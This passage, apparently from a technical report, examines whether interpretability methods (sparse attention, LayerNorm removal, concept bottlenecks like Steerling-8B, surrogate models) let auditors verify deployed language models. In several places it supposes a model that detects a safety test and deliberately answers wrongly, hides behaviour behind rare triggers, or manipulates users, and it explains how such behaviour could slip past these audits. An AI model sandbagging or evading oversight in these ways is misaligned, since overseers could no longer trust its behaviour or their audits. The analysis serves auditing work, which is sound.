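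One task was to complete "Then, Mary and John went to the park. Mary gave a ball to" with "John". Another was to complete a range of years with an end year later than the start year. Across the tasks and both models, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. In a separate analysis of how GPT-2 completes "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model accounted for 80% of the connection between features for "large" and the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original. Such an analysis also took minutes instead of hours on the sparse model, because closed edges have no effect to measure.

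When Draye and colleagues ranked heads by their average effect across many prompts, the sparse GPT-2 needed more heads than the original on the task with years. They suspect that the sparse model uses different circuits for different prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found little overlap between the circuits for different prompt templates in models trained from scratch with few nonzero weights. An auditor who traces one prompt in a sparse model may therefore learn little about how it handles other prompts, even if the developer deploys that same model.

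A clean attention pattern is also easy to misread. Meister, Lazov and colleagues point out in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* that attention usually operates on internal representations rather than on the input words. In three text classification tasks, they found only a weak relationship between each word and the representation at its position, with or without sparse attention. An edge to the position of "large" shows where the head read from, but the activation there may hold information from other words.

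### Whether the small circuit was there before

Copying is the clearest example. Draye and colleagues gave GPT-2 a string of letters followed by the same string without its final S, and the model had to supply the missing letter. By their measure, the sparse model used 9 heads and the original used 61. The original may also have relied on a small circuit, which the ranking method failed to separate from dozens of heads that contribute little. Or the original may have spread the copying over many heads, and retraining moved it into a few.

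The first version of the paper is ambiguous about whether the circuit was already in the original model. It describes the method as "surfacing the minimal functional backbone underlying model behavior", which suggests that it was, but also describes the information flow as reorganised. In a 2026 revision, Draye and colleagues state that they are not trying to preserve the original model's circuits and that they expect the sparse model's circuits to differ.

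Their measurements support this. The lists of most important heads in the original and sparse GPT-2 overlapped by about 40 to 50%. Whether that is more than chance depends on the length of the lists, since two random lists of 10 of GPT-2's 144 heads would share about 7% of their heads, while two random lists of 60 would share about 42%. Individual edges overlapped with the strongest edges in the corresponding original head by only 5 to 10%, compared with 2 to 5% for randomly matched heads.

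The edge comparison may understate the similarity, because a strong edge may not be useful. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) found that in 55% of an original GPT-2 model's heads, the first token drew at least 30% of the attention, whatever that token was. If the sparse model drops these edges to the first token and keeps the useful ones, the overlap will be low even where the two models compute the answer the same way.

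Draye and colleagues also tried keeping only the strongest edges in each head of the original models, without retraining. Performance dropped significantly, even though this left more edges than the sparse models have. So the original models depend on many weak edges, at least for predicting text in general. Zhou, Li and colleagues, in *Full Attention Strikes Back*, argue that ordinary models are already sparse and need only about a hundred training steps to work with sparse attention. They want to process long texts with less compute, and they argue that only a few heads need to read the whole context. A task such as copying could still be spread over many heads.

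Retraining probably kept the model's general method of copying but changed which parts carry it out. Researchers widely believe that ordinary models copy with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The sparse model's heads show this pattern more cleanly. An auditor could reasonably expect the original model to copy in the same general way, but could not reasonably expect that disabling the same nine heads would stop it.

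A direct test would first keep those nine heads in the original model, replace every other head's output with its average over many prompts, and check whether the model still copies. If it does, the original already had a circuit in those heads that was sufficient for the task. If it doesn't, the original may still have an equally small circuit elsewhere, and the auditor would have to search for it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable method called Edge Pruning, which uses gradient descent to learn which connections a model can lose without changing its behaviour. If Edge Pruning finds a circuit of similar size in the frozen original, retraining may only have made that circuit easier to find. If repeated searches succeed on the sparse model and fail on the original, retraining probably created the circuit. The searches need repeating because,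 as Barez and colleagues warn, this kind of optimisation is partly random and sensitive to its settings.

Even a successful search could find a circuit that can copy but that the original model doesn't normally use. To check this, the auditor could run the original on a string that ends in T, then insert the circuit's activations into a run on the string that ends in S, changing nothing else. If the original relies on the circuit, its answer should change to T. The auditor could also save the model at intervals during retraining and measure the effect of the nine heads at each point. If the heads had almost no effect at the start and gained it gradually, that would be strong evidence that retraining created the circuit.

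Until someone has done such tests, a clean report on the sparse model is weak evidence about the original. Barez and colleagues give the same warning about interpretable proxies in general. The retraining objective, like the one for adapting a model to a dictionary, does little to preserve a hidden behaviour whose trigger is rare or absent in the training texts.

### Removing LayerNorm

The second kind of retraining removes a single, well-understood operation. LayerNorm rescales an activation before each attention and feed-forward layer and once more before the output:

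$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the activation's entries, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned lists of numbers, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. LayerNorm keeps training stable, and nearly all large language models use it or a close variant.

LayerNorm makes analysis harder because it divides by $\sigma$, the activation's standard deviation, which depends on everything that earlier parts of the model have added. Suppose an activation has two entries and one part of the model has written (2, −2). The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 2, so LayerNorm outputs (1, −1), ignoring $\gamma$ and $\beta$. If a second part adds another (2, −2), the activation becomes (4, −4) and the standard deviation becomes 4, so the output is still (1, −1). Removing the second part would therefore not change the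 output, but a method that holds $\sigma$ fixed at 4 attributes half of the output to that part.

Direct logit attribution, a common way to estimate how much each part of a model adds to the score of a possible next token, makes this simplification. Baroni and colleagues compared its estimates for GPT-2 small's attention heads with the effect of removing each head's output from the final activation. The average error was 49% of the average effect.

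Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced LayerNorm's standard deviation $\sigma$ with a constant, its average over a sample of text. This makes the operation linear, so neighbouring weights can absorb it. Doing this everywhere at once broke GPT-2 small beyond repair, so Heimersheim disabled one LayerNorm at a time and finetuned the model in between. The first token and the markers between documents have unusually large standard deviations, so Heimersheim used a separate constant for them until near the end. The process used about 500 million tokens and took about two hours on one GPU.

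Heimersheim also finetuned a copy that kept LayerNorm, to separate the effect of removing it from the effect of finetuning. On OpenWebText, the dataset used for finetuning, the loss was 3.000 nats without LayerNorm and 2.966 with it. On The Pile, a more varied collection, it was 2.900 without and 2.850 with. Heimersheim estimated that a 0.05 nat increase in loss is like shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters, and did not expect developers to accept this in a production model.

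Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They added a penalty for differences in standard deviation between tokens, which made training more stable. The table gives their losses in nats on The Pile, excluding sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

| GPT-2 size | Original | Finetuned with LayerNorm | Finetuned without LayerNorm |
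|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

In the Large model, finetuning alone accounts for about nine tenths of the increase. An auditor who studies a finetuned copy faces this kind of drift whatever the purpose of the finetuning. Longer training did not close the remaining gap between the models with and without LayerNorm.

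### What changed besides the average loss

On the unfiltered Pile, the average loss of the XL model without LayerNorm was 130 nats, compared with 2.44 for the original. The median loss rose only from 1.01 to 1.09. Baroni and colleagues think extreme overconfidence on a couple of sequences explains the difference. The filtered text does not include those sequences, so an evaluation on that text alone would have missed the failure.

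All of the models without LayerNorm were overconfident to some degree. In GPT-2 Medium, the average gap between confidence and accuracy reached 3.4 percentage points. One cause is the loss of confidence neurons, which are neurons in the last feed-forward layer that write large numbers into the activation but don't promote any particular token. They mainly increase $\sigma$, so LayerNorm shrinks everything else in the activation and the model becomes less certain. When a constant replaces $\sigma$, these neurons can't lower the model's confidence this way. Baroni and colleagues replaced the output of each of the three strongest confidence neurons with its average. This raised the original model's loss but had no effect on the model without LayerNorm.

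An auditor who used GPT-2 without LayerNorm to study how GPT-2 expresses uncertainty would conclude that confidence neurons don't matter, although the original model uses them. Confidence neurons work by changing $\sigma$, so researchers who hold $\sigma$ fixed when they analyse ordinary models would miss them too. This counts against Heimersheim's 2024 inference, based on GPT-2 performing well without LayerNorm, that such analyses probably don't miss important behaviour.

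Removing LayerNorm eliminates the error in direct logit attribution, but the attributions are exact only for the modified model, in which a head may contribute more or less than it does in the original. Attribution patching, a fast approximation to swapping activations between prompts, did not become more accurate, although researchers had blamed LayerNorm for some of its errors.

Heimersheim did not know whether findings from the modified model would transfer to the original, and proposed studying the modified model mainly because understanding any capable language model would be progress. Baroni and colleagues say it can be used as a proxy for the original, but "with caution". An auditor can repeat any test on both models because they have the same heads and neurons. Baroni and colleagues compared the confidence neurons in the two models and found what the modification had disabled.

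## Building the explanation into the deployed model

An auditor who studies a retrained copy of a model has to show that the original works the same way. A developer can avoid that problem by designing the explanation into the model before training and deploying the same model that the auditor examined. The best-developed method is to have the model compute its output from a list of concepts with names people understand. No list covers everything in a language model, however, so designers add an unlabeled channel. The value of the explanation then depends on how much of the computation goes through that channel.

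### Concept bottlenecks

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020, originally for classifiers. It works in two steps:

$$x \xrightarrow{\ \phi\ } c \xrightarrow{\ \psi\ } y$$

The network $\phi$ gives the input $x$ a score for each concept on a fixed list, and the function $\psi$ computes the output $y$ from those scores alone. A bird classifier might score "red wings" and "hooked beak", then choose a species from a weighted sum of the scores. If it picks the wrong species because it missed the hooked beak, a user can correct that score and rerun $\psi$.

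Training requires examples that come with both the right answer and the right concepts, and it minimises two penalties together:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}\big(\psi(\phi(x)),\,y\big)+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{concept}}\big(\phi(x),\,c\big)$$

The task loss penalises wrong answers, the concept loss penalises wrong concept scores, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Without the concept loss, nothing in training would require the score labelled "hooked beak" to track hooked beaks.

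If two species share every concept on the list, the classifier can't tell them apart, because $\psi$ receives nothing else. The designer of a bird classifier can add another concept, but a language model has to predict surnames, punctuation, rhymes and the indentation of computer code, and its predictions get worse if the list omits any of these. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes the usual solution, which comes from a 2024 design for generative models. The first step produces unlabelled scores $u$ alongside the named ones, and the output depends on both. An extra loss discourages the unlabelled scores from repeating information in the named ones.

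### A library of 33,732 concepts

Steerling-8B is a language model with about 8 billion parameters from Guide Labs, which builds models of this kind. The company described the model in full in August 2026. No suitable list of concepts existed, so Guide Labs first had to make one.

A language model attached descriptive tags to 44 million short passages from 6.6 million documents, producing about 14 million different tags. Guide Labs grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning, discarded incoherent clusters, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. A smaller model then learned to assign the resulting labels to text and annotated the training data, about 11 billion passages.

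Some of the labelled concepts are hard to recognise. Guide Labs showed nine people the words most characteristic of 100 concepts, without the concepts' names. They judged that the words formed a recognisable idea in 55% of responses and were incoherent in 17%. In a second test, on 34 of the concepts, people rated how well names fitted the words. The library's names scored 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other participants had written. The automatic annotation is noisier. On text that the annotator had not seen, a language model judge gave the annotator's labels an average relevance of 2.94 out of 5, where 2 means that the concept is minimally present.

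For a safety audit, the list's coverage matters more than its length. Science accounts for 38% of the concepts and medicine for 8%, which reflects the subjects of the training text. Only about eight labels are for categories relevant to alignment. An auditor looking for deception or sandbagging would have few named concepts to check and have to hope that the model represents such behaviour with concepts on the list.

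### Splitting a token's score

Steerling-8B's concept module sits between the main network and the output layer. The main network produces a final activation $h$ for each token position. In an ordinary model, the output layer multiplies $h$ by a list of weights $W_y$ to get the score of each possible token $y$, and higher scores become higher probabilities. The module first divides $h$ into three parts:

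$$\hat k=\sum_i k_iK_i,\qquad \hat u=\sum_j u_jU_j,\qquad \varepsilon=h-\hat k-\hat u$$

Each named concept $i$ has a learned direction $K_i$, and the module computes how active the concept is, $k_i$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The unlabelled channel works the same way with directions $U_j$ and activations $u_j$. It has 101,196 entries, three times as many as the named list. The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unlabelled concepts for each token. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever they leave out. Because the output layer only multiplies and adds, each token's score splits into the same three parts:

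$$\text{score of }y=\underbrace{W_y\cdot\hat k}_{\text{named}}+\underbrace{W_y\cdot\hat u}_{\text{unlabelled}}+\underbrace{W_y\cdot\varepsilon}_{\text{residual}}$$

Suppose the model is writing an email that begins "Please reply with your" and gives the token "password" a score of 5.5. For simplicity, let activations have two entries, with $h=(2.0,\,1.5)$ and $W_{\text{password}}=(2,\,1)$.

| Part | Activation × direction | Added to $h$ | Added to the score |
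|---|---|---|---|
| Named: "computer security" | 0.8 × (1.0, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.4) | 2.0 |
| Named: "polite requests" | 0.5 × (0.4, −0.4) | (0.2, −0.2) | 0.2 |
| Unlabelled concept | 0.5 × (1.4, 1.8) | (0.7, 0.9) | 2.3 |
| Residual | | (0.3, 0.4) | 1.0 |
| Total | | (2.0, 1.5) | 5.5 |

The named concepts supply 2.2 of the 5.5, or 40%. An auditor who saw only those concepts would conclude that the model is writing a polite email about security. If the unlabelled concept represents phishing, that conclusion is badly wrong, even though every number in the table is exact.

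The split is exact because Guide Labs defines the residual so that the three parts always add up to $h$. In normal use, the output layer therefore receives the same activation as it would without the module. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) shows this in a step-by-step diagram of the model, where one step removes the concept information from the activation and another adds it back. Exactness guarantees that the account leaves nothing out, but the sum would be just as exact if the 33,732 named directions were random, so it takes other evidence to show that the named entries mean what their labels say.

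The split also predicts the effect of some changes. If an auditor sets "computer security" to zero and leaves the other parts alone, the score of "password" falls by exactly 2.0. The other parts have to stay fixed because recalculating the residual after the change would add the 2.0 back. The prediction covers only the scores at that step, and choosing a different word there may change everything the model writes afterwards.

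### Getting the model to use its concepts

The module would be useless if the model ignored the named concepts and put everything in the residual. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* therefore combines four losses:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{LM}}+\lambda_{\text{concept}}\mathcal L_{\text{concept}}+\lambda_{\text{rec}}\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}+\lambda_{\text{indep}}\mathcal L_{\text{indep}}$$

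The language-modelling loss $\mathcal L_{\text{LM}}$ penalises wrong predictions of masked tokens. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model. It fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 and can do so in any order, whereas most language models generate tokens from left to right.

The concept loss compares the model's concept activations with the annotator's labels. A label says that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not where, so training combines the activations $k_{c,t}$ of concept $c$ at the masked tokens $t$ into a single probability:

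$$k_c^{\text{passage}}=1-\prod_t\,(1-k_{c,t})$$

One strong activation is enough to satisfy the label. For example, with activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 at three tokens, the probability for the passage is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.78.

The reconstruction loss trains the unlabelled channel to reproduce whatever remains of $h$ after subtracting the correct named concepts, which shrinks the residual. The independence loss penalises correlation between the named and unlabelled parts, so it detects only linear relationships. If a named quantity takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, its square is completely determined by it but has zero correlation with it, so an unlabelled channel could hold the square without penalty.

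Guide Labs also deletes the residual at random during training, 10% of the time at first and 30% later, so that the model can't rely on it too heavily. Early in training, the output layer receives the annotator's labels in place of the model's own concept activations. Guide Labs gradually makes this substitution less often, until the output layer receives only the model's activations. In a trial with a smaller model, phasing out the labels too early had no effect on capability, but it lowered the match between concepts and their names from about 3.7 to 2.6 out of 5. A language model rated the match by comparing each name with the tokens that the concept promotes most. A model can therefore perform equally well whether or not its concepts fit their names.

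### What the module costs

The module makes up about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. If the library stays the same size, this share shrinks as the network grows, from 89% for a 10-million-parameter network to a projected 1% or less in the largest current models.

To measure the effect on performance, Guide Labs trained left-to-right and diffusion models of several sizes, with and without the module, and fitted curves to their losses. It concludes that the module causes a small penalty that stays fixed as models grow. According to these curves, ten times more compute lowers the loss of a left-to-right model by about 13% without the module and 15% with it. For diffusion models, the figures are 11% and 15%. Guide Labs attributes the apparently faster improvement with the module to the smallest models, which start at a disadvantage because the concept library takes up most of their parameters.

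These results are evidence against a growing penalty, but the controlled comparisons cover only a factor of about 50 in compute, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations. The company's summary describes the experiments as covering three orders of magnitude. The range is wider only if it includes Steerling-8B, at 7.6 × 10²² operations, and Guide Labs did not train a matching 8-billion-parameter model without concepts. The curve fitted to small models predicted a loss of 2.61 nats for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72.

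The base Steerling-8B model averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged 57.8%, ranging from 48.2% for LLaMA 2 7B to 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. Steerling-8B's average is about 11% lower than theirs, close to Guide Labs' figure of roughly 10%. The version finetuned to follow instructions averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, 26% lower than the 45.4% mean of five peers. Factors other than the concepts may have contributed to either gap. Guide Labs reports that it hid too many tokens late in training and used too little mathematics and code, and that training on a further 150 billion tokens recovered much of the lost performance.

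### How much passes through named concepts

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* puts the concept module's share of each token's score at over 84%. The later technical account gives 87.6% for the base model and 89.3% for the instruction-tuned one. This figure, called concept contribution, adds up the sizes of the named and unlabelled parts and divides by the total for all three parts:

$$\frac{|\text{named}|+|\text{unlabelled}|}{|\text{named}|+|\text{unlabelled}|+|\text{residual}|}$$

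In the "password" example, the combined share for named and unlabelled concepts is 82%, but named concepts supply only 40% of the score. Guide Labs publishes the combined figure, so the overall share that goes through named concepts alone is unknown. A total of 89% could be 80% named and 9% unlabelled, or 9% named and 80% unlabelled.

The combined share rises with scale. It went from 62% to 85% during Steerling-8B's initial training, and it was higher in the small models that used more compute. Extrapolating that trend gave 91.5% for Steerling-8B, somewhat more than it achieved. But the share can rise without the model becoming any easier to read. In a trial with a smaller model, storing the unlabelled directions without compression raised the share from about 80% to 90%, because a larger unlabelled channel left less for the residual.

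Removing the residual makes the figure 100% by definition. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier version of the design in which the output layer received only the named and unlabelled parts. Guide Labs later compared the two designs in a smaller model, and the one without a residual had a much higher loss. It also scored 31% instead of 36% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending in which guessing gives 25%. The company kept the residual, which lets the finished model perform better by using information that the concepts don't capture.

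According to Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, researchers can get some idea of what an unlabelled concept represents by checking which tokens its direction promotes most. Sparse autoencoders need the same after-the-fact labelling, which risks producing a plausible but wrong label. The advantage over a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is that the model already uses these directions, so researchers can study them without inserting a lossy reconstruction.

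### Auditing the model that users reach

Guide Labs offers the instruction-tuned Steerling-8B to outside partners through a platform that is available by invitation as a research preview (Plant and Guo, 2026, *Introducing Clarity*). An auditor can read the concept activations from the same computation that produces a user's answer, so no one has to estimate how much the explained model differs from the deployed one.

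Later changes can still invalidate an audit. Instruction tuning raised the measure of overlap between named and unlabelled parts from 1.55 to 2.86, so findings about how cleanly the base model separates them don't apply to the tuned model. In Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), an auditor identifies the concepts behind a harmful output, such as instructions for explosives, and then suppresses them while the model runs. The system with suppression differs from the one the auditor examined, so it needs its own tests. In the same post, Guide Labs offers to trace an output to the training documents that shaped it, but the technical account describes a method that finds training passages similar to the output, with no claim that they caused it.

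Guide Labs' own tests show that control through concepts works, but imperfectly. To steer the finished model towards a concept, the company adds the concept's direction to the activations in several layers of the main network. The later layers can respond in complicated ways, so the output layer's exact arithmetic no longer predicts the result. At the end of initial training, about a third of the less frequent concepts never became active, however strong the steering was. Additional training on steered examples raised the combined score for expressing the concept and writing well from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2, about what the earlier version scored when the prompt simply described the concept.

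An independent test was less favourable. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Steerling-8B 400 patient cases, 144 of which needed urgent or otherwise careful attention. It recognised 51 of them. They then tried to correct its mistakes by resetting the 20 named concepts most associated with each type of hazard. On the cases written by physicians, the model had originally caught 47 hazards and missed 85. The most successful setting, which surprisingly switched the hazard concepts off, fixed 17 of the misses but made the model miss 25 hazards it had caught before. Switching off random concepts fixed 26 misses and caused 29 new ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

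These changes look much like chance variation. If the model had answered every case again, with the same 36% probability of raising the alarm each time, it would have fixed about 30 misses and broken about 30 detections. Basu and colleagues sampled the original answers randomly, and if they did the same in the steered runs, much of the change may have had nothing to do with concepts. Either way, they found no sign that the named hazard concepts controlled the model's hazard judgements.

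To explain this, Basu and colleagues note that 99.92% of concept activations were below 0.01 and infer that the concepts contribute almost nothing. That inference is weak because, with 33,732 concepts, about 27 are still active at a time, as expected from a model designed to use at most 32. They also describe the library as medical, though medicine makes up only 8% of it, and they replaced concept activations directly, which Guide Labs did not train the model to follow as a form of steering. The test therefore provides little evidence about how much concepts contribute in general, but it does show that an auditor can't assume that changing a concept will change the behaviour its name suggests.

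### Concept leakage

A concept leaks when it carries information that its label does not describe. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the example of a concept called "sports" that also encodes gender. The model's arithmetic is still correct, and changing the concept still has exactly the predicted effect on the scores. But a person who reads that "sports" contributed to a hiring recommendation would not learn that gender influenced it.

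Leakage arises because the task loss rewards any information that improves predictions, wherever it is stored. Suppose a bottleneck model has a concept for "formal tone" but none for "this is a safety test". A formal passage could have an activation of 0.90 in a test and 0.80 otherwise. Both values count as formal, so the concept loss would barely penalize the difference, but a flexible second step could learn to behave differently above 0.85. An auditor would attribute the change in behavior to tone, when it actually depends on whether the passage is part of a test.

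Steerling-8B's output layer can't apply a threshold like that. Changing a concept's activation can only shift the token scores along that concept's fixed direction, in proportion to the change. But that direction may include unrelated words. When Guide Labs subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, the scores of "problem" and "breakpoints" rose, so the company had to limit suppression to the words that the concept promotes. A concept may also activate for reasons unrelated to its label, because the main network computes its activation from the whole context.

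One way to reduce leakage, used by Koh and colleagues, is to train the second step only on correct concept labels, so that the task loss doesn't influence the predicted activations. But the second step then isn't trained on the mistaken predictions it will have to handle in use. Guide Labs compromises by switching gradually from labels to predictions, and this ends with a period in which the task loss can again shape the activations. The unlabelled channel and the residual may reduce some of the leakage, because the model can store extra information there without distorting a named concept. However, the named concepts then account for less of what the model does.

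Even concepts with no leakage leave most of the computation unexplained. Steerling-8B's main network has 32 layers, and the concepts appear only after the last one. They can show that "computer security" raised the score of "password", but not how the network computed that security was relevant. If the model detected a test and deliberately answered a chemistry question wrongly, that computation could happen in the earlier layers and reach the module as ordinary chemistry concepts. Guide Labs accepts this limit and says it does not claim that humans can understand the whole model.

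### How SoLU's hidden features got through

Anthropic encountered a similar problem in 2022, with a design that had no named concepts. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues tried to make individual neurons easier to read by changing the activation function, the operation that a feed-forward layer applies to its neurons' values. Their replacement, SoLU, multiplies each value by its share under a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1 and favours the largest:

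$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)=x\odot\mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

SoLU preserves a feature that activates one neuron strongly and shrinks a feature that is spread over many. Take a layer of eight neurons. If one has the value 4 and the rest are zero, SoLU reduces the 4 to about 3.5. If four have the value 1 and the rest are zero, it reduces each 1 to about 0.18. Measured by vector length, the spread-out pattern is half as large as the concentrated one before SoLU and about a tenth as large afterwards. Training should therefore favour features that each have their own neuron.

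More neurons became readable, but the model performed worse. Elhage and colleagues restored performance by adding a LayerNorm after SoLU. In the example above, the LayerNorm rescales the two patterns so that they are equally large again. The researchers found evidence that the model was using this rescaling to pass spread-out features through the layer. SoLU may have made some features easier to read while making others harder to find.

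Anyone who inspected only SoLU's readable neurons would have thought the design had worked. Both SoLU and Steerling-8B needed an extra route for information to perform well, but an auditor can at least measure Steerling-8B's residual separately for every token. SoLU's spread-out features shared neurons with the readable ones, so there was no comparable measure of how much the readable neurons missed.

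### Experts with readable roles

Another approach is to divide a model into modules with recognisable jobs. In a mixture of experts, a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Ordinary training divides the work among the experts in whatever way lowers the loss, and that division is often hard to describe.

In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025), Yang, Venhoff and colleagues keep most neurons within each expert inactive and route tokens to the experts that need the fewest active neurons. On chess and ordinary text, their model performed about as well as dense models, in which every token uses the whole network, and its neurons were easier to interpret. Their language experiments were at the scale of GPT-2, so they don't show whether a large chat model built this way would also perform as well as a dense one.

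In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2025), AlKhamissi and colleagues assign the roles in advance. They divide a pretrained model's layers into four experts, for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world, and use a training curriculum to make each one specialise. The resulting model scored higher than comparable models without specialised experts on seven reasoning benchmarks. Designs like these take much less compute than training a model with nearly all its weights at zero, which OpenAI estimates takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary model. But they need more memory than a dense model that does the same work per token, because every expert has to be available even when the router doesn't select it.

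When AlKhamissi and colleagues removed an expert, performance fell on tasks related to its role. This shows that the tasks depend on the expert, but the expert may also do other things. The roles are broad too, so a social-reasoning expert would probably be active both when a model comforts a user and when it manipulates one. An auditor would have to look inside the expert to tell the difference.

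## Studying a simpler stand-in for the deployed model

A developer has to choose a design like Steerling-8B's before training, and may have to accept lower performance. With a finished model, the developer can instead leave the weights unchanged and give auditors a simpler stand-in to study. Users still get the original model, but the auditors' findings are about the stand-in. Experiments on small models show that a stand-in can match the original almost perfectly on familiar inputs and still mispredict it on unfamiliar ones, so a good average match is not enough to support a safety claim.

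### Choosing the questions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a general definition of a stand-in. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to find responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper treats every explanation of a model as a simpler model, built to answer a chosen set of questions about the original. A question can be about ordinary behaviour, such as what the model outputs for a certain prompt, or about an intervention, such as what it would output with a certain neuron switched off. The error of a stand-in $e$ is

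$$L_\mu(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\Big[D\big(q(\mathfrak C),\,S_e(q)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathfrak C$ is the original model together with the inputs under study, and $q$ is a question drawn from the chosen distribution $\mu$. The original's answer is $q(\mathfrak C)$, the stand-in's answer is $S_e(q)$, and $D$ measures how far apart the two answers are.

The error depends heavily on $\mu$. Suppose a stand-in mispredicts the original on 1% of ordinary requests and on 40% of requests for help with a crime. If requests for help with a crime make up a tenth of the test questions, the error is 4.9%. If they make up a thousandth, the same stand-in has an error of 1.0%.

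Several very different stand-ins can also share the lowest error, and then the questions can't show which one describes the original. *Dead Salmons* recommends reporting all of them and repeating the analysis on a network with random weights. If the method finds an equally convincing explanation there, its explanation of the trained network is worth little.

LIME, which fits a simple formula around a single prediction, only asks about inputs close to the chosen one. Slightly simplified, its objective is

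$$\hat g=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-d(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

The original model is $f$, and $g$ is a candidate from a class $G$ of simple models, such as linear formulas. LIME samples inputs $z$ around the chosen input $x$ and weights the squared error at each one by its closeness $\pi_x(z)$, which depends on the distance $d$ and a width $\sigma$. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complicated formulas. With a width of 1, a sample at distance 0.5 gets a weight of 0.78 and a sample at distance 3 gets 0.0001. An error of a given size counts about 6,300 times as much at the nearer point, so a formula can have an excellent fit by LIME's measure and still be badly wrong further away.

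A simpler stand-in is easier to fit well over a small region, but the explanation it gives can change with the region's size. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) fitted linear classifiers to a neural network that classified points using two features. As they shrank the region around one point, the fit improved and the coefficient of one feature changed from positive to negative. They suggest examining a range of region sizes instead of choosing one in advance.

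### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested how well simplified models predict the behavior of the originals on new kinds of input. They began with strings of brackets. To close "([" correctly, a model has to find the most recent bracket still open. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep, and scored how well they predicted closing brackets at least 10 positions away from the matching opening bracket.

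The trained models seemed to solve the task in two steps. The first layer estimated how deeply nested each position was, and the second used that depth to find the matching bracket. The researchers then simplified the second layer's attention in three ways. Each query and key in these models is a list of 32 numbers.

- Dimensionality reduction finds the directions along which the queries and keys vary most in 1,000 training strings, and discards the rest.
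- Clustering replaces each query and key with the nearest of a small set of typical ones, also taken from training strings.
- One-hot attention puts all of the attention on the highest-scoring token. It doesn't depend on any data.

The table compares two of these with the original. Clustering went wrong in much the same way as dimensionality reduction.

| Test strings | Original | Dimensionality reduction | One-hot attention |
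|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar bracket patterns | All correct | Nearly 100% agreement with 4 dimensions | Close agreement |
| New bracket patterns | Nearly all correct | Considerable disagreement | Close agreement |
| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% correct | Less accurate with 8 dimensions | Slightly more accurate |

An auditor who tested the four-dimensional version only on familiar patterns would have thought it an almost perfect replacement. But even the eight-dimensional version failed on some deeper strings, at depths 11 and 12, that the original got right.

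Friedman and colleagues traced the errors to which features the simplification kept. Whether a bracket's depth is odd or even stands out in the queries and keys, while the exact depth is a finer detail. The simplified models kept the odd-or-even feature, so they often attended to a bracket two levels too high or too low. At depths that never occur in training, the original model may also use directions that hardly vary across the training strings, which dimensionality reduction discards. Fitting the simplification to more varied data might help, but it could still drop a feature that is weak but important.

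In the second experiment, Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in about 202,000 real Java functions, then simplified one attention head at a time. When the original model predicted a character correctly, the simplified model agreed with it more often on new Java functions than on JavaScript, PHP or Go functions. The difference was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the function. Reducing one head from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on these words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. That head appeared to be an induction head, the type that ordinary models are thought to use for copying.

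There was no discernible gap on Java functions nested more deeply than those in training, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. When the task was to turn instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, a gap appeared for longer sequences but not for new combinations with the verb "jump". All of these models are tiny, so the percentages can't be applied to a large chat model. But the results show that an auditor can't infer agreement on one kind of unfamiliar input from agreement on another.

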